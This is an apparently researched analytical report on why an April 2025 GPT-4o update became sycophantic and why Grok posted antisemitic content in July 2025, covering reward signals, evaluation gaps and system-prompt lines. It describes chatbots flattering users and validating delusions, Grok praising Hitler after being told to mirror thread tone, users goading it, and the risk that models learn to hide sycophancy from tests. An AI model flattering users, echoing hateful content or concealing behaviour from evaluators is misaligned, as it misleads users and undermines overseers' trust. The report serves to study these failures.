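Each team tests its own change, sees the candid reply win, and reports no problem, because the fault appears only in the combined model. There, the primary signal still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin as before, but it has too little weight to decide the outcome. Either change alone cuts the candid reply's lead from 0.22 to 0.06, so the teams would have had some warning if they had measured the lead as well as the winner.

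The example makes OpenAI's explanation plausible without confirming it. In the example, both changes add weight to approval, which describes the thumbs signal reasonably well. It isn't obvious that fresher data and better memory would have the same effect, and OpenAI hasn't explained how they would have weakened the primary signal.

OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* suggests that memory could have some effect because a model can use its record of a user to choose answers that would please them. This could make flattery more personal and so more persuasive, especially for someone who talks to ChatGPT every day. Memory can't explain ChatGPT's enthusiasm about joke business plans, since praising those required no knowledge of the user.

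### The system prompt

OpenAI's second post mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair. Aidan McLaughlin had suggested on X that the prompt was part of the problem, and a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted its text. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports Pliny's comparison of two versions. The earlier prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", which the later one replaced with instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

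If the prompt text is genuine, OpenAI had told ChatGPT to match the user's vibe, and a model that mirrors an excited user will sound excited about the user's idea. The instruction would then be a company choice that contributed to the failure. But Pliny compared the prompts from before and after the repair, which doesn't show whether the line was added with the April update or had been there for months. If the line was old, it couldn't explain the sudden change by itself, though it might have had a stronger effect on the newly trained model.

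The repair is also the best evidence in OpenAI's account about the model's judgement. Rewording the instructions helped without any retraining, so GPT-4o could often give a better answer when asked for one, and its failures weren't simply due to a lack of ability. Its judgement may still have been shallow, since a reminder to be honest might work by making the model consider something it had overlooked. OpenAI reported no experiment that would test this, such as asking the updated model to check its first answer.

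According to VentureBeat, Jang thought system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully, and said OpenAI would rely more on training. The company's decision to roll the model back fits that view.

### Approval was already in the training

People who worked on GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that user approval had shaped the model from the beginning, in a different form from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data used in the April 2025 update. Readers of OpenAI's second post might think user approval entered the model's training only with that update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the thumbs data as a reward before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

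The Journal's report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), also appeared in the newspaper Mint, and Low (2025) reposted it in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two answers to the same question and asked which was better. OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal, a method staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

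Before GPT-4o's launch, versions trained heavily in this way did little better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI then put one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one, and it did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the signal in later updates, although some employees had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. One person who had worked on the model said that the effect on daily use was "a 'wow' bump" rather than an ordinary statistically significant one.

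Approval rose sharply while measured ability hardly changed, which is close to what the proxy argument predicts. A defender could reply that tests of science and reasoning don't measure much of what people want from a chatbot. An answer can be clearer, better organised or kinder without being more correct, and users may reasonably prefer it. We can't tell from the votes alone whether users preferred answers for those reasons or because the answers flattered them.

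The Journal's sources were anonymous. A later Journal article, which To Vima carried as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, repeats that user comparisons trained GPT-4o's updates, but it relies on the newspaper's earlier sources and so isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI's public statements are consistent with the claim. Its second post lists "do users like them" among the questions that reward signals are meant to answer. In a December 2025 memo, quoted in the report that Low reposted, chief executive Sam Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

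If the insiders are right, OpenAI added the thumbs signal to training that already favoured approval. That would help explain how one more signal could have such a large effect. In the invented example, a company that starts with *w* at 0.3 needs only one further change, not two, to cross the threshold.

### How the model passed its tests

OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault before launch. Its second post sets out the checks that a new version goes through.

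| Check | What it looks for | What happened in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Whether experienced staff find the model helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no result that stood in the way of launch |
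| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to expose dangers) | Severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, in the most advanced models or risky new products | OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran them on this update |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a few users | Users who tried the model seemed to like it |

The safety evaluations focused mainly on misuse by people with bad intentions, while flattery does the most damage to well-meaning users who trust the answer. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

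No test at this stage measured sycophancy. That is hard to excuse, because OpenAI had already written the rule that the model broke. Fortune pointed out during the rollback that OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of the release process. It wouldn't have had to write a test from scratch, either. Georgetown Law links to two public collections of test questions about sycophancy, one of them from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

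The A/B tests failed for a different reason. They worked as designed, but they measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then tested it partly by counting them. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. If the Journal's sources are right about LUPO, the same was true of the side-by-side comparisons. The tests therefore gave OpenAI much less independent evidence than it seems to have thought.

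Averages also hide rare but serious harms. In a hypothetical trial of 10,000 conversations, a flattering version might raise the share of satisfied users from 80% to 84% and encourage five people to stop taking their medication. The results would show 400 more satisfied users, and could include those five, since a person in the middle of a delusion is likely to approve of a chatbot that agrees with it. Testers would have to check for dangerous advice directly, because thumbs ratings can't detect it.

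The remaining check was the human testers, and here the newsletter Interconnects is sympathetic to OpenAI. It says a company might check hundreds of signals before a release, and that odd models are common and hard to diagnose. A tester who feels uneasy about a model that has passed every other check may doubt their own judgement. This explains why the unease was easy to dismiss. It also suggests that a company should decide in advance how much weight to give such unease, because the pressure to explain it away will be greatest when all the scores are good.

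### The decision to launch and version "HH"

OpenAI said it could either withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" or trust the good evaluations and A/B results. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was the wrong call.

This admission is enough to meet the standard for company choice, because if OpenAI had decided otherwise, the behaviour would have stayed within a small trial. How much the decision-makers knew is still in dispute.

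*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to the article, engineers built many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested those on some users. The winner was a version staff came to call HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

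The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite these concerns.

The employees' account is hard to reconcile with the second post, in which OpenAI wrote that "sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to the employees, the team responsible for tone was calling the problem sycophancy and had a place to discuss it.

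Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI's sentence covers only what testers flagged in hands-on testing, and in the same sentence OpenAI admits it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Slack channel may have been part of that discussion but not of the formal test results. The Times article places the channel between the vibe check and the launch but gives no date. If this reading is right, OpenAI told the truth but left out something readers would have wanted to know.

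The post may instead have been wrong. Employees who disliked the launch have a reason to remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and OpenAI has a reason to remember them as vaguer because it was explaining a public failure. Three people agree on a specific detail, which is better evidence than a general impression, so some staff had probably identified sycophancy before 25 April. It is unknown whether anyone described it that way to the people who approved the launch.

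The Times article includes no reply from OpenAI about HH or the Slack channel. It does quote a spokesperson, Hannah Wong, on the wider charge that the company pursued engagement. She said OpenAI tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

Some retellings go further than the evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the Model Behavior team warned against the release and management approved it to prioritize engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team thought HH felt off and that performance metrics outweighed this concern. They don't report that the team asked OpenAI to stop the launch, or that anyone knowingly accepted flattery for the sake of growth.

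Altman's remarks suggest that he knew of the tendency by the time of the launch. The Decoder reported that, while the update was rolling out, he said it had improved the model's intelligence and personality but admitted that ChatGPT "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix. He evidently saw this as an annoyance to correct later, not a reason to wait.

Georgetown Law's brief describes the launch as following a year of cuts to safety work. OpenAI dissolved one of its safety teams in May 2024, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. These facts are consistent with a company in a hurry, but nothing published connects them to this update. More time for the existing tests might not have helped, since none of them measured sycophancy.

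### Return visits as a second proxy

OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the things that an A/B test measures, but explains the launch by saying that users liked the model. In their Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who return daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI by April 2025. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, said that hiring an audience-measurement company in early 2023 had been controversial inside OpenAI, because researchers didn't see why it mattered if people used their demonstrations.

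Wong's defence is reasonable up to a point, since people do return to useful tools. But they also return to things that flatter them, and nobody can tell from a count of visits which reason brought them back. Return visits are therefore another proxy in the Goodhart's law sense, one step further from the user's interests than a thumbs-up, because the user doesn't have to judge the answer.

OpenAI used return visits to help choose among finished candidates, though nobody in these accounts says it trained GPT-4o directly on them. But choosing the best of several candidates on a flawed measure has much the same effect as training on it. Suppose five versions are equally accurate and differ only in how much they flatter. If flattery brings people back, the most flattering version will tend to win the trial, even if training didn't reward flattery.

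The same fault could have entered twice, first when OpenAI trained the model with the thumbs signal and again when it picked HH over the other candidates. The second step makes two of the explanations harder to separate. A misleading measure guided the selection, but people chose that measure, saw the result and heard from colleagues that something was wrong.

### Which version OpenAI restored

Sources disagree about which version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored in the rollback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), a DeepLearning.AI article, says it was the version from 20 November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was GG, the version from late March 2025, and To Vima also reports a March version.

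OpenAI's release notes show that the rollback almost certainly restored the 27 March version of GPT-4o, not the November one. They list updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 20 November 2024 and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. The entry for 29 April reads, "We've reverted the most recent update to GPT-4o". Returning to the November version would have meant undoing the January and March updates as well. The confusion may come from the names that OpenAI gives models for outside developers. When it released the March version, it offered developers an undated snapshot and said that a dated one would follow in the coming weeks, so the November model may still have been the newest with a date in its name.

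The answer matters because the March version was itself sycophantic. On the weekend of the incident, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries take this to include GG, and explain that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's release notes for GG had described it as slightly more concise, with fewer emojis and a better understanding of what users meant.

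Another early sign came in March, when Altman and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked staff to look into it. Some of the emails may have come before even the March update, which was released near the end of the month.

The thumbs data that OpenAI added as a training signal in April can't have caused flattery in March. It may explain why the problem became so much worse, but something else had already made the model more inclined to agree with users. The best candidate on record is the long use of side-by-side preferences, and growing flattery from one update to the next is what one would expect if training kept rewarding approval. The evidence is still thin, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the versions on the same questions, so we have to rely on Altman's phrase and users' impressions.

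Given that timing, the rollback only returned GPT-4o to an earlier stage in the same line of development. It removed the most blatant behaviour, and OpenAI called the restored version more balanced.

### What OpenAI promised to change

The reforms in the two posts address different causes. On 29 April, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It would adjust its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and would let more users test versions before release. It also wanted to give users more control, including a choice of several default personalities.

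The list of 2 May is mostly about reviewing models before launch. OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and made-up answers as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process and check more generally whether models follow the Model Spec;
- give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early;
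- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment on blocking launches addresses the April failure most directly. Under such a rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH despite its scores. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* welcomes the change but expresses astonishment that the rule didn't exist already. It also proposes giving the expert testers a veto, so that anyone who wants to launch must convince them first.

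Early access for volunteers looks less promising. People who sign up to try new versions of ChatGPT probably like it already, and if OpenAI mainly counts how many of them like the new version, it will repeat the weakness of the A/B test. The volunteers would help more if they described what bothered them.

Neither list includes a promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* treats this as the main gap, as does Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive. Shear argued that a model trained to score well on maths problems may cheat at maths, which does little damage, but a model trained on users' reactions will learn to manipulate users. He wanted OpenAI to stop training on those reactions altogether.

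That seems too strict, because a company that ignored its users would lose useful feedback, such as a thumbs-down on a wrong answer. The company has to learn from complaints without rewarding flattery, and OpenAI's proposed remedy, long-term satisfaction, only partly solves this problem. It would catch flattery that people tire of after a week, but not flattery that someone enjoys for months while making worse decisions.

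OpenAI later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't become too powerful, according to the report that Low reposted. That same month, Altman was asking for better use of user signals. These statements are compatible, since a company can use a signal more skilfully while giving it less weight, but they show that OpenAI still had the same reason to use it.

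Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also told Goldman that a company that tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If OpenAI trained models to pass a new test for sycophancy, they might likewise learn only to hide the behaviour.

### What OpenAI never published

OpenAI named likely causes in what it called an "early assessment", but didn't quantify their effects. It hasn't published the weights on its reward signals before and after the update, or an ablation, in which developers retrain the model without one of the changes to see how much of the fault disappears. Without an ablation, nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and how much from memory, fresher data or the combination of these changes.

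The posts also don't include figures for how much more often the April model endorsed a bad idea than the March model did, how many users took part in the A/B tests, or by how much they preferred HH. The decision to overrule the testers would look careless if that margin was narrow, and easier to understand, though no wiser, if it was large.

Georgetown Law's brief of July 2025 also asks who authorised the release, what standard the model had to meet, and what internal reports said about sycophancy beforehand. It found that OpenAI had given only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

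Critics disagree about how much these gaps prevent a verdict. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes John Pressman, who thought that OpenAI's post gave too little detail to know whether the incident was "a deployment booboo or a five alarm fire". It replies that the post gives enough detail to condemn the decision to launch, since OpenAI admits that it had no test for an obvious fault and overruled the people who sensed it, but agrees that less is known about how training produced the flattery. This distinction is fair, because the case for a company choice rests on a decision that OpenAI has publicly described and regretted, while the case for a misspecified reward rests on the company's own diagnosis, supported by insiders' recollections but no published measurements. Some of the missing records may come out, because in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI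 for documents on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

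## xAI's account of Grok's posts, and what the public record shows

Employees who had worked on GPT-4o told reporters a good deal about OpenAI's update, but outsiders studying Grok's posts have had to rely mainly on xAI's own explanations, posts that users saved, and the instructions xAI publishes for @grok. xAI began publishing those instructions in May 2025, after an earlier failure.

### The "white genocide" replies

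In mid-May, @grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In one exchange Czopek describes, a user asked whether a claim about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, and the reply discussed attacks on white farmers without mentioning baseball. No evidence supports the idea that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers, but Musk and President Donald Trump had both promoted it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that the Trump administration was granting refugee status to dozens of white South Africans that same week.

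Two computer scientists suspected the system prompt, according to Platformer, because someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output very quickly, and didn't care about side effects, would edit it. xAI more or less confirmed this. It said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May, The Decoder reported, and that the resulting replies violated its guidelines and core values. The edit had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't say who had made it. The company restored the earlier prompt, promised to post its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and said that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review.

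The company had given a similar explanation in February. Users who asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of doing so. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said Musk was not involved. He said the system was "working as it should" because users could see the prompt and xAI reverted it once they complained (Fortune, 2025).

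In both cases Grok's errors matched a particular instruction, as one would expect if the instruction caused them. It is less clear that the company chose those instructions, because xAI blamed individuals who had acted on their own. Even if that is true, the company had twice let someone change a public chatbot's instructions without an effective check. The July posts fit the pattern less neatly, because Grok had no known instruction to praise Hitler.

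### The first explanations in July

xAI posted its first notice about the July replies at around 7 PM Eastern time on 8 July, within an hour of switching @grok off. It was removing the "inappropriate posts", it wrote, and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like a check on finished replies, which can stop a hateful reply from appearing without changing whatever led the model to write it. The notice went on to claim that "xAI is training only truth-seeking" and that users' reports helped it to "update the model where training could be improved", according to Axios. Anyone who read this on the night would have concluded that something had gone wrong in training.

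About an hour earlier, @grok had posted that its praise of Hitler was "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". CBS News quotes it as adding, "As Grok 3, I condemn Nazism and Hitler unequivocally". The chatbot generated these statements, not the company, although xAI used the same account for its official notices. thezvi pointed out that a model doesn't reliably know how its developers built or changed it. Grok's replies about its own version or instructions are therefore weak evidence, though people shared many of them that week as admissions.

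On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which gave more weight to the role of the users who had provoked it. He later blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok into saying crazy things", as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reported. In programming, a regression is a change that breaks something that used to work.

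These explanations are partly compatible, since a faulty prompt can make a model too eager to please, which users can then exploit. But within a few days the official explanation had shifted from training to the prompt, and xAI's next statement ruled out training entirely.

### The statement of 12 July

xAI published its full explanation late on Friday 11 July in California, by which time it was Saturday on the east coast. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported that it blamed a system update.

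Each time somebody tags @grok, xAI's software assembles the instructions and posts that the model uses to write its reply. xAI said the fault was in this software, "upstream" of the model. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, an update caused the software to add "deprecated" instructions to the new ones. Programmers had retired these old instructions but not removed them from the code.

The update was active for 16 hours, almost exactly the time between 11 PM and the shutdown at 3:13 PM the next day. So xAI ended the episode by turning the account off, and repaired the code afterwards. xAI also said its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. If so, the company let @grok keep posting for at least three hours after it knew something was wrong, and that was a company choice whatever had caused the replies.

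xAI then ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation on a prompt is much easier than the kind that OpenAI would need for GPT-4o, since nobody has to retrain anything. Engineers can give the model the same thread with one line of the instructions missing and see whether the reply improves. Engadget reproduced the three lines that xAI identified as the culprits. They told Grok to:

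- be blunt and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct";
- take in the "tone, context and language" of a post and mirror them in the reply;
- answer as a person would and "keep it engaging", without repeating information that the original post already contains.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company said it had deleted the old instructions, reworked the system, and replayed the problematic threads to check that the problem was gone.

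xAI's diagnosis is more specific than any OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because xAI named the exact words it blamed. But outsiders have had to take it on trust, because xAI didn't publish how many threads it had tested or how often Grok gave a hateful reply with and without each line.

Later accounts sometimes mix up the May and July incidents. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of what users think of system prompts, says xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for Grok's racist replies in July. xAI gave that explanation in May, but in July it described a faulty update and accused nobody of acting without permission.

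### How ordinary instructions could produce vile replies

None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or violence, and a company might give similar advice to the person who runs its social media account. The lines' effect depends on the thread Grok is replying to.

The instruction to reflect a post's tone is the most dangerous of them. Neumann and colleagues describe a ranking that developers use to settle conflicts between the texts a model receives. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's message and then material from web searches. The model should follow lower-ranking text only where it agrees with higher-ranking text. Under this ranking, an antisemitic post carries little authority, but a system prompt that tells the model to reflect the post gives the post the company's authority. GPT-4o's reported instruction to match the user's "vibe" had the same weakness, though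 ChatGPT was copying one enthusiastic user in private and @grok was copying strangers in public.

The line about offending people makes a chatbot that has learned to refuse hateful requests more likely to comply, because it presents refusal as timid political correctness. Grok's posts that day often had the same dismissive tone. NPR collected some of its replies to users who objected, including phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy".

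The instruction to be engaging and avoid repetition may have led Grok to escalate. If a thread already contains an insinuation about Jewish surnames, a reply that isn't allowed to repeat it has to change the subject, disagree or go further. Disagreeing would conflict with the instruction to reflect the tone, and changing the subject would hardly be engaging. xAI didn't make this argument about repetition, but it said that the wish to engage users had overridden Grok's values.

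The exchange about Hitler shows how the lines could have worked together. It took place in the comments under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists. Torba had just celebrated Grok's remarks, writing "Incredible things are happening". A user there asked which historical figure could best deal with the "problem". Ordinarily a chatbot would reject the premise. A chatbot that was trying to sound like the other users, avoid being dull and not worry about causing offence would be much more likely to give the answer they wanted.

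Some of Grok's other replies support xAI's diagnosis. thezvi noted that when a Jewish user asked, Grok said it opposed genocidal "solutions", as one would expect from a chatbot that adapts to whoever is asking. The "MechaHitler" name seems to have come from a user who asked Grok to choose between it and an antisemitic joke name. Grok chose "MechaHitler" and described itself as "engineered for maximum based output". "Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about unpopular opinions. xAI printed the restored instructions in full in its statement, and they described Grok as "maximally based". The match may be a coincidence, since the word is common on X, but it is what one would expect if the old instructions were in the prompt.

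### Replies from before the code change

Axios dates Grok's antisemitic reply about Hollywood to 5 July, more than two days before the update that xAI blamed. thezvi reproduced the exchange that led to it. Someone wrote in a viral post that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", without saying what. A user asked Grok what this meant, and Grok listed ideological bias, propaganda, forced diversity and "anti-white stereotypes". Another user then asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put these themes into films, and Grok named Jewish executives. The second question was leading, but Grok had already introduced the idea of anti-white films itself.

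Grok's political answers had also shifted. Asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, it said this would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In the same thread, a user remarked that the published prompt hadn't changed and suspected the part of the system that finds sources for Grok. If that part had started to fetch partisan material, Grok's answers would have become partisan without any change to the model or its instructions.

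The code update can't have caused replies that came before it. Either something else had already changed Grok, or Grok had been giving such answers for longer than most people had noticed. Some evidence supports the second possibility. In mid-May Grok had written that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". During the July incident, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, pointed out that Grok had used the antisemitic catchphrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this wasn't new, though he still thought the latest prompts had turned it into "an antisemitism machine".

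The posts of 8 July were far worse than the Hollywood reply. On 5 July Grok attributed its most hostile claims to critics, while on 8 July it praised Hitler in its own voice. The restored instructions could explain why Grok became so much worse overnight, but not why it was already repeating antisemitic tropes over the weekend.

### The line that xAI didn't blame

xAI had also changed its published prompt over that weekend, and the file's public history shows the changes.

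| Date in 2025 | Change to @grok's published instructions |
|---|---|
| About May | A warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media |
| 6 or 7 July | Added: assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and don't shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims |
| 8 or 9 July | Deleted: the line about "politically incorrect" claims |
| 12 July | Added: "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated", with a line about not fearing to make fair criticisms |
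| 15 July | Deleted: a line that gave Grok a dry sense of humour, allowed vulgarity and told it to "never parrot the crap from context" |

Neumann and colleagues give the dates of the last three changes. NPR dates the weekend's addition to Sunday, while Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the AI education nonprofit CivAI, dates it to Monday in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). NPR and Neumann's group also differ by a day on the deletion. Time zones may explain both differences, and neither affects the argument.

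Many observers at the time blamed the "politically incorrect" line, which was a deliberate choice by xAI. Hansen considered the new instructions more aggressive than the earlier ones. According to The Decoder, the New York Times tested successive versions and found that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right.

xAI deleted the line during the crisis, left it out of its list of causes, and put a close relative of it back within days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found a similar permission in the revised instructions, with the added condition that "empirical evidence" must support the claim. Perhaps xAI's tests had cleared the line. It may also have wanted to keep the line because Musk had publicly asked for a less politically correct chatbot. The company's silence about the line doesn't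 tell us which.

For much of the 16 hours, Grok's prompt apparently contained two permissions to be politically incorrect, one from the weekend and one from the restored set. Even careful ablations could have understated the effect of one permission if engineers removed it alone, because the other could have kept the behaviour going. xAI did find that the restored permission mattered, so the two weren't fully interchangeable. But it didn't say whether it had tried removing both, or whether the old instructions produced the same behaviour without the weekend's additions.

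On 15 July, xAI deleted a line warning Grok against parroting "crap from context". That line is a small point in the company's favour. It is an obvious remedy for a chatbot that copies the tone of hateful threads, so somebody at xAI seems to have believed that Grok was doing this.

xAI made another change on 15 July, instructing Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025). This addressed a separate problem that users found after the launch of Grok 4, the company's next model.

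### Instructions missing from the public file

xAI had started publishing its prompts in May so that outsiders could check them. In July, that check failed. Willison searched the published history for the line about offending people who are politically correct and didn't find it. He called the company's manual process for updating the file "clearly not adequate for the job" and suggested that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live. In *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the machine-learning teacher Jeremy Howard likewise said that the public file didn't match what xAI was running.

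The absence of the old lines from the main prompt file is consistent with xAI's explanation. The surrounding software could have added them each time it assembled a text for the model, so that Grok received them while the file stayed exactly as published. But nobody outside the company can confirm the explanation from the file.

The gap matters more for the promises xAI made in May. Requiring review before employees modify the prompt does little good if an update to other code can also give the model instructions.

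### Posts that nobody asked for

Musk's explanation that people had manipulated Grok fits some of the worst examples. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users asked for the violent sexual fantasies. Will Stancil, a liberal activist targeted in many of those fantasies, told the Washington Post that it was as though Musk had "decided to take the seat belts off" (Harwell and Tiku, *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate*).

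But Engadget reported that Grok produced Nazi references "even without being prompted to do so in some cases". @grok normally posts when somebody tags it, so Engadget presumably means that nobody had asked for such content. Manipulation by the user can't explain those replies, but Grok could have been copying hateful material that other people had already posted in the thread.

One of the restored instructions might also have contributed, though xAI didn't list it as a cause. It required Grok to bring up any news, backstory or world event related to a post ("you must mention it"). A harmless question about the Texas floods could then lead Grok to bring up the troll account that had mocked the dead children, along with what people were writing about it, and so introduce hatred into a conversation that had contained none. CBS News reported that several users noticed Grok appeared to be taking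 information from far-right troll accounts.

Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, thought the bigger question was whether Grok's rants came from mass prodding by users or from biased instructions. He told Harwell and Tiku that tricking a chatbot into saying terrible things matters less unless it indicates how the chatbot normally performs. xAI could have answered him from its own records by sorting all of Grok's replies from those 16 hours by whether the thread already contained hateful posts, but it has not published such a breakdown. If xAI's explanation is right, the hateful replies should cluster in hateful threads. If many came from ordinary threads with ordinary background material, something else would have to be the cause.

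### Did retraining contribute?

Many observers doubted that instructions alone could have changed Grok so much. thezvi thought the natural assumption was fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), with the prompt changes "helping things along". Read also thought, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, that a new prompt is generally not enough to change a model's personality so completely. Both wrote before xAI named the three lines, so they were judging the weekend's published changes, which are milder than an instruction to copy the tone of an extremist thread.

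The case for retraining starts with Musk's statement in June that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then "retrain on that". His request that month for "divisive facts" fits that plan, and xAI also mentioned training in its first notice on 8 July. The worst posts came less than three weeks after Musk described the plan. That is too little time to rebuild a large model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one takes far less data and computing. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator quoted by thezvi, thought that the normal way to change a model's politics would be to use thousands of tasteful example answers on touchy subjects, and that crude prompting would produce "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions".

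Cooper (2025) reported in The American Prospect that the AI specialists he interviewed agreed Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning Grok, changing its prompt, or both. Cooper himself argued that training a model to be "anti-woke" would activate everything antisocial it had learned, and cited emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also began praising Hitler. This would explain why Grok went far beyond conservative opinions, but only if xAI had carried out such training, and the specialists had no inside knowledge that it had.

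Others suspected that xAI had replaced the model behind @grok. Talia Ringer, a computer science professor at the University of Illinois, told Harwell and Tiku that the change might have been a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which xAI officially introduced later that week. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models as a hobby, came to the same view after @grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. Read explains that Grok 4 later also tended to identify with Musk when users asked for its opinions. The similarity is suggestive, but a model can adopt someone's voice for many reasons, including something in the thread. @grok's description of itself as Grok 3 is evidence against this, though a chatbot can easily be wrong about its own version.

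xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the underlying language model seems to rule out both suspicions. It can mean two different things, though. If xAI meant that the update on 7 July didn't alter the trained model, the claim follows from its description of the fault. If it meant that the model's training made no difference to the outcome, its tests as described couldn't show that, because they varied the instructions and apparently kept the same model.

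To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose engineers give two versions of Grok the same 1,000 provocative threads and count the hateful replies.

| | Ordinary instructions | With the restored lines |
|---|---|---|
| Model before retraining | 1 | 5 |
| Model after retraining | 4 | 200 |

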